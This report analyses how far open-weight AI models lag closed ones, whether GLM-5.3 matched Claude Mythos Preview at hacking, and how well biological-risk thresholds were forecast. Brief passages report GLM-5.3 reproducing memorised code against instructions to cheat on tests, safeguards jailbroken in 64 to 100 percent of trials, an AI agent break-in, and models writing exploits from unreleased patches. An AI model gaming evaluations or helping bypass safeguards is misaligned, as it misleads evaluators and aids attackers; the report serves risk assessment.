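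Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so Ihle and colleagues had to judge, for each performance level, whether an untested model would have reached it first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgments and overruled it where they thought it was too cautious. This left about 110 measurements.

### Levels that no open model has reached

The average lag between closed and open models usually counts only the capability levels that open models have already reached. Suppose closed models pass level A in month 0, level B in month 3 and level C in month 6. Open models pass A in month 5 and B in month 8, but have not passed C by month 20. The average of the completed lags is five months, even though open models are already 14 months behind on C. If open developers take longest to copy the most difficult abilities, the average is too low and leaves out the abilities that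 planners most want to know about.

The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict when an open model would reach 60.

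Ihle and colleagues call their measure backward-looking because it measures how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open models have now. A government that has just seen a closed model cross a threshold wants to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will be before an open model does the same. Nobody can measure that lag until the open model arrives.

The gap in scores gives a rough estimate of how long open models need to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open models an average of 8 points behind on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, open models would need eight and a half months to reach the level closed models had in May, about twice the four-month lag that Epoch AI found by looking back. The estimate was too long on at least one scale, since Raschka puts Kimi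 K3, released that summer, only 95 days behind.

### Closed models that outsiders have not seen

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch AI counts only those with enough public test results. A developer may therefore have had a stronger model for months before either of them counts it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also calculates that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5.

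Those days can change the lag a great deal. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December. Measured from the assumed end of training, the lag was 289 days.

Whether the extra months help depends on who knows about the model. A hospital can't prepare for an unannounced model, but the organisations with access to Mythos Preview could start at once.

### Why the estimates differ

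Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, and in October 2026 it published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimates the lag in hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives no lag but names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembles, so the months in the table are counted from those models' releases.

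| Source | What it compares | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | General ability | About 12 months | Rough figure |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | 6 months under a stricter rule; 90% range of 7 to 11 points |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Some scores come from the developers themselves |
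| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Possibly too long, because of how testers run open models |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Unpublished internal tests |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Shorter on small tasks, longer on whole attacks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | "Similar" to GPT-5.2, not an exact match |
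| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | "Similar" to Opus 4.6, not an exact match |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Rests on one open model |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | Rests on one index |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to nearly seven, so a three-month difference between two estimates need not mean that the lag has changed.

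Part of the spread comes from task length. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The longer lag is still more relevant to a threshold that concerns complete attacks. That lag may be shorter in practice, because AISI put little effort into elicitation and an attacker might put in more.

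The lag also varies by kind of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. It puts the lag behind the closed frontier at up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

The largest difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train on questions that resemble those in a public test, and Ihle and colleagues suspect that open developers do this more than closed ones. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests. A private test is therefore a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work, which includes most real attacks.

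But eight to ten months may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which supplies two of the eight private benchmarks, and this could have raised its models' scores. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass a level early by luck. Ihle and colleagues nevertheless speculate that the lag in real work is longer than on any benchmark, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from.

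Analysts also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the ECI many times from resampled test results. In its May estimate, it counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so it is defensible to say either that Kimi K2.6 had caught up or that it had not. The 5% rule suits planners who want to be ready for an early crossing.

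The rise in Epoch AI's general estimate from 3.5 months to four is no evidence that the gap is widening. The new figure is well inside the old estimate's range, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

The lag has changed by much more than that at other times. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model on the ECI until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka measures a 71-day lag for the same model at release, while Cloutier and colleagues find that it overtook only the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI also compared Chinese models, including closed ones, with American models, and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

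### A forecast that the gap would vanish

Around June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not trust the result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag across all 18 was almost flat at just under five months. In coding, the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The same models and method thus suggested either that open models would soon catch up or that the gap was barely changing, depending on the benchmarks used.

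There was also reason to doubt the straight line before any outcome was known, because developers who catch up by copying have less to copy as they get closer. The decline in the lag should therefore slow before the lag reaches zero. Suppose the lag, meaning how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is now, falls steadily from 12 months to zero over two years. Open developers then cover 36 months of closed progress in 24 months, one and a half times as fast as closed developers did. Extending the line past zero would put open models in the lead and still advancing at that faster pace.

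On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka used a different index from Dborin, so the check is not exact, but the gap had clearly not closed.

The flat line was more accurate, though still almost two months too high. That result also depended on the date of the check. On 4 November, when Kimi's weights came out and the lag was 64 days, the shrinking line was closer.

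### What keeps open models close behind

Closed developers have the advantage in computing power. Most leading open models are Chinese. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of which it labels speculative, DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-5 eight months earlier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead.

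Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain some of this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which ran a security evaluation of GLM-5.2, suggested that Z.ai had developed the model by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, Z.ai published a model trained on GPT-5.5's answers within eight weeks of GPT-5.5's release. Interconnects doubts that distillation is decisive and expects the balance to survive restrictions on it.

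Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a closed developer can probably delay it by limiting the model to a few trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Other developers can still learn from published research that a result is possible.

Open developers have also gained a lot from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two models share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Those gains were enough to make GLM-5.3 the leading open model on the Cyber ECI.

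A lack of money could slow open developers down. Interconnects expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, possibly by the end of 2026, and thought the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. A collapse in funding would therefore give some warning that open models were about to fall further behind.

A developer can abruptly change the lag by deciding which models' weights to publish. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but, according to Epoch AI's data, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface. Alibaba, which publishes many open models, did the same with Qwen3-Max. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it had not yet published the weights, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the US government appeared to be considering rules for open models. Interconnects argues that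 a national ban would fail because a developer in another country would eventually publish an equivalent. One capable developer can end the lag at a given level by publishing, so caution by most of the others does little to delay open models.

### Will the gap widen or narrow?

Cloutier and colleagues make the most specific case that the gap is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed developer made a large advance that others then learned to reproduce. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

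The halving depends on what counts as a match. Ihle and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 had reached several of o1-preview's levels after 4.3 months, and by that measure the gap did not shrink in the next era. Cloutier and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Three eras give only two ratios, and an open model that catches the first model of an era may still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

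Their account of why the gap moves in cycles is more convincing than the halving. It explains how the gap can shrink for two years and then widen again when a closed developer finds something new. Extending a straight line from the shrinking phase wouldn't predict that widening.

The case for a widening gap is based on feedback from users. Interconnects argues that developers now improve models largely by training them on practical tasks, and that closed developers can learn directly from people who use their coding agents at work all day. Ihle and colleagues' data also suggest the gap is widening, since the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. But the lag on several general scales stayed within a few months, even though closed developers had more computing power throughout the period.

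In hacking, AISI's figures show the lag narrowing from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Barry's later estimate for a newer open model is 6–7 months. The two use different tests, so the lag may not have widened again. AISI said its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, however, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) was already comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.

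This disagreement adds little uncertainty to long-range forecasts. Suppose closed models are expected to cross a threshold in 12 months, with the 10-month spread that the cost data suggest, and open models follow six months later, give or take three months. If the two errors are independent, the spread for the open model's crossing date is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 months, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the closed model's date. Once a closed model has crossed, only the lag is left to forecast, and a three-month error is half the expected wait.

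## Has an open model matched Mythos Preview at hacking, and how long did it take?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Mythos Preview's score on a test of finding software flaws. It also came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of building working attacks. But when Epoch AI combined many hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was only about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

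Mythos Preview became an informal hazard threshold because Anthropic withheld it over its hacking ability, and many people then asked when an open model would catch up. No company's policy names it as a threshold.

### From April to September

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases the open model GLM-5.2 |
| 16 July | Moonshot offers Kimi K3 through an interface and promises the weights by 27 July |
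| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| Around 28 August | Z.ai is due to publish GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported on 14 August that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 publicly in about two weeks, after security checks. The weights were on Hugging Face by 6 September, roughly 143 to 152 days after Mythos Preview. If Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, open developers took more than six months to reach the same point.

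Organisations with access to Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test GLM-5.2. The newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). "Matching Mythos Preview" can therefore mean matching the April version or the stronger May version.

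### Kimi K3 fell well short

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the first leading open model released after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage on the way to a complete exploit, which is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. The last stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

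Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the best US models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

*How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* (2026), a website that tracks how quickly open models are catching up, notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete any of AISI's simulated network attacks. If one success counts as a match, an open model matched Mythos Preview in July, less than four months later. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

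An attacker may not need a reliable model. With a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying is easy in this simulation, though, because there are no defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. On a real network, the first failed attempt could alert the target. The simulation also starts with the attacker already inside the network.

### GLM-5.3 on different tests

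Some published comparisons use Mythos Preview, and others use Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic also restricts to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3's results depend heavily on what each test measures.

| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Had it matched Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos Preview: 83.1% | Yes |
| Anthropic's test of building working exploits | 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% | Nearly |
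| ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Unclear, but well behind Mythos 5 |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Unclear, but well behind Mythos 5 |
| Irregular's multistage attacks | 3 of 13 completed | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test | Unclear, but well behind Astra |
| CAISI's overall estimate | About four months behind | Leading US models | Roughly |
| Cyber ECI | 6–7 months behind | Closed frontier | No |

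The CyberGym result gives the shortest lag, but it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos Preview can. The benchmark contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, and GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos Preview is about 21 of them. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, a technical summary published with the weights, several other models score almost as high. Kimi K3 scored 80.0% but completed no exploits on ExploitBench, so a high CyberGym score doesn't show that a model can turn a flaw into a full attack.

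GLM-5.3 may also have seen some of the answers. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can find a flaw by comparing the two versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

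CyberGym also draws on open-source code, so GLM-5.3 may have scored higher by remembering material from its training. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so Mythos Preview's score may also be inflated. Z.ai blocked web access and removed the projects' change histories to stop GLM-5.3 from looking up answers, but the model could still use what it learned in training.

#### Building exploits

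Mythos Preview's measured gains were mainly in building exploits, so tests of that ability are the most relevant for judging whether an open model has caught up. Anthropic said no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it announced the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym became available over the following month.

GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 on both. In ExploitGym, it built 105 exploits in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 built 181 and 247. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%. These comparisons don't show whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 may be better than Mythos Preview.

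Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview directly. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the test found no clear difference. But this is only one test. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and had warned that others would soon catch up, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

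#### Whole attacks and combined scores

Irregular's tests are closer to complete attacks. Its 13 scenarios require a model to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Closed models began making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

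AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares this with the nine of ten scenarios that GPT-6 Astra completed in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in ability.

The same article reports CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US models. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was mid- to late April, around the time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months points to a date between mid-January and the end of February. The estimates differ by only two or three months, but Mythos Preview's release falls between the dates they imply.

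These results suggest that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at finding known flaws and was close to it at building exploits. Nobody has shown that it can carry out a complete attack as reliably. If a government's threshold concerns help with individual exploits, an open model had probably crossed it by early September. There is too little evidence to say whether one had crossed a threshold that concerns whole operations.

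Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are newer open models than GLM-5.3. Because GLM-5.3 is still available, open models can do at least as well as it did.

### Why the developer was surprised

As Z.ai expanded the post-training that separates GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, hacking ability developed "faster than we expected", according to the model card.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai gave the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, each with a task to complete, and rewarded successful attempts. Many tasks resembled long software projects. In one, the model had to find out why a training system was slow, speed it up and prove that the change hadn't made the results worse.

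Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the model's attempts. Z.ai accepted this agent's grades only if the agent had approved a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Z.ai's own tests show how uneven the gains were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
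| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 exploits | 130 exploits |
| Terminal Bench 3.0, difficult work on a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

CyberGym leaves less room for improvement because GLM-5.2 already scored 77.2%. But building an exploit also takes many steps that depend on one another, and a model that learns to persist with long software tasks can probably use the same skill there. The sixfold rise on Terminal Bench 3.0 fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

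Outside testing supports Z.ai's account of the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The model's hacking ability was only partly unplanned, although Z.ai calls it "emergent". Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Unexpectedly, its ability to exploit flaws grew even more. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should therefore expect it to get better at exploiting them too.

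A forecaster who estimated hacking ability from the computing power used to train base models would have had no reason to expect a jump between June and August. The evidence of the jump was in the results of Z.ai's training runs, which outsiders couldn't see until the company announced the model.

### What forecasters expected in April

Anthropic predicted in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date. The tracking website put the chance of "full parity" with Mythos Preview before the end of 2026 at 85%.

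The tracker defined parity as matching Mythos Preview on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond for scientific reasoning, SWE-bench Pro for software engineering and CyberGym for hacking. For each benchmark, it fitted a growth curve to the best scores so far and extended the curve to Mythos Preview's score. It repeated this with 1,000 random resamples of the data and took the share that reached that score by 31 December as the probability for that benchmark. It then multiplied the three probabilities to estimate the chance of parity.

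Multiplying these probabilities assumes that progress on each benchmark is independent of progress on the others. If the chance of parity were 95% on each of the three, multiplying would give a combined chance of 86%. But a better model usually improves on all three at once, so the combined chance would be closer to 95%. By itself, this mistake makes the forecast probability too low.

A larger problem has the opposite effect. The tracker was described as measuring how long "downloadable" models would take to match Mythos Preview, but its curves were fitted to all models without restricted access, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4. The closed models were ahead of open ones in reasoning. The best open model was 6.1 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond and gaining about two points a quarter. At that pace, open models would have caught up in January 2027, after the deadline.

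Each curve also rested on only five or six points. Resampling them shows how sensitive the curve is to individual models, but can't account for future shocks or a change in the trend. The 85% therefore looks more precise than the evidence allowed.

In August, GLM-5.3 passed the tracker's hacking mark but not its reasoning mark, scoring 91.7% on GPQA Diamond against Mythos Preview's 94.5%. The hacking score caught up first, even though the tracker had argued that general reasoning leads to coding ability, which leads to hacking ability, and that reasoning would not hold open models back. Someone waiting for parity on all three tests would have missed the hacking threshold being crossed, which mattered most for security.

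A simpler forecast was more accurate. According to the tracker, open models had most recently taken 106 days to match a closed model at software engineering. Adding 106 days to 7 April gives 22 July, five or six weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. AISI later estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, which gives a window from 7 August to 7 November. GLM-5.3 came out within that window, and it counts as a match for Mythos Preview if the measure is CyberGym or Anthropic's exploit test.

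By CAISI's estimates, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both trailed closed models by about four months, so open models repeated the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with no extra delay. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that open models had not yet completed that jump.

Even a rough estimate of the lag was much more useful here than extending AISI's February trend, which would have been off by 17 months. Once Mythos Preview existed, forecasters no longer had to predict when closed models would jump to its level, which had been the hardest part.

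### Did an open model cause the expected damage?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the warnings made in April that releasing Mythos Preview openly would be very dangerous. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, expected "chaos" as attackers learned of previously unknown flaws in almost all software. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

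Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that these fears had been exaggerated. He considered GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that even if Mythos Preview had been accidentally released in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated an existing problem rather than created a new level of danger.

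This argument has three weaknesses. First, GLM-5.3 may not be equal to Mythos Preview, particularly at carrying out complete attacks, so a quiet month after its release can't fully show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly. Second, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, whereas an open release in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Third, attacks can take months to discover, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

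Later in October, a wave of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and some people began calling the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 30 October, Lambert said he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes he now expected the software industry to make.

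October's events don't prove the pessimists right either. A disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, and defenders with closed models may have found many of these flaws. Cryptocurrency companies were often robbed long before GLM-5.3. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 built a website that could steal Firefox users' files, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit it.

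Defenders can use open models too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed US models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

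Epoch AI's work on Firefox supports Papadatos's concern about speed. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more flaws may therefore give attackers more to work from until users install the updates.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are unlikely to prevent this. Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can't enforce that limit on downloaded copies. By early September, Hugging Face had counted more than 410,000 downloads.

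## How well was the biological threshold predicted?

When a model writes a working exploit, testers can run it to confirm that it works. But good advice from a model is only part of what an attacker needs to cause biological harm, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, therefore argues that the help models give people will probably increase gradually rather than cross a single clear line into danger. That makes the crossing hard to date, even afterwards. However, forecasters did predict when models would reach a particular score on one biological test, and models have since reached it.

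### A test of virologists' practical knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with material it considered too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

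Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The score is low partly because the multiple-choice version gives no credit unless a person selects every correct answer. SecureBio suggests another reason, which is that the answer key represents what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models are good at identifying it, perhaps because they have learned from the writing of many experts.

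Models passed different human benchmarks on this one test more than two years apart.

| Level on the VCT | First model known to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 |
| OpenAI's 31% warning line | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if no earlier model did | October 2024 |
| The best of five teams of virologists | o3 | April 2025 |
| Every virologist tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By early April 2026 |

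### A forecast that was more than five years late

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to outperform the best of the five teams on the VCT only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team.

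If "after 2030" means January 2031 at the earliest, most participants' forecasts were at least five years and eight months too late. They expected to wait years, but the wait was months. This error was far larger than in the hacking forecasts, where changes took about a quarter to two-thirds of the expected time.

However, this forecast relied on judgement, while the hacking forecasts extended measured trends. A trend line might have done much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in October 2024. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored about the same as the average virologist eight months earlier, scores were rising by 1.4 points a month. A straight line through those two results reaches 43.8%, o3's score, in late May 2025, little more than a month after o3 achieved it.

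Forecasters couldn't have drawn that line in early 2024 because the test that supplies the scores wasn't finished. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that public models had overtaken the experts many months before SecureBio's evaluation could confirm it. The line would have given a good date for the 2025 crossing, but it predicts too much progress after that. It gives about 59% for April 2026, when SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

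Williams and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

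These estimates are rough. The median estimate is higher for a high test score than for half of non-experts actually being able to make a virus, though it would be odd if the test score were more dangerous. Superforecasters were less alarmed by the test, and their median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

The safeguards behind the 0.4% figure offer less protection when models are open. The first is that developers keep the weights of leading models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The second is that major economies require companies that make DNA to order to check customers and their purchases. If an open model has the dangerous ability, only the second safeguard remains.

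### Developers acted before they knew

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Neither company had established that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible for Claude Opus 4, as it had been for every earlier model. One reason was a trial in which people planned how to obtain a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored 2.53 times as high as those who didn't. Anthropic had set its line for significant risk at five times, but the comparison group scored 25%, so reaching that line would have required a score of 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, the trial couldn't have shown that the model was over the line, so a result below it was weak reassurance.

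In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. When it released GPT-5 in August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. More than a year later, it was still treating Astra as High only as a precaution.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that the companies' tests are weak evidence that amateurs could succeed, but that Anthropic was largely justified in acting on them. Waiting for proof would have meant leaving the model without the safeguards while researchers ran long laboratory studies.

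A forecast of when a developer will act is different from a forecast of when a model becomes dangerous, because a cautious developer acts earlier when evaluators are less sure where the threshold lies. Suppose evaluators think that real danger begins somewhere between 44% and 52% on the VCT. A cautious developer then has to act at 44%. OpenAI's best score took a year to rise from 44% to 52%, so the developer may act up to a year before the danger begins.

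It also means that the actual crossing has an earliest possible date but no latest one. If Anthropic was right about its earlier models, none of them crossed before May 2025. But without a trial showing that a model gives novices meaningful help, nobody can name a date by which one had definitely crossed. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, written after GPT-5's release, put the median date for help to novices in late 2025. That was a few months after the companies acted, but it may have been much too early if the crossing is dated by proof of real help.

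The wording of a question can make a similar difference. The same post quotes a forecasting platform that gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a model at this level by the end of 2025, even though Anthropic had applied the corresponding safeguards in May. Few people had made predictions, and they may have been slow to update, or they may have read the question strictly, since Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule the level out.

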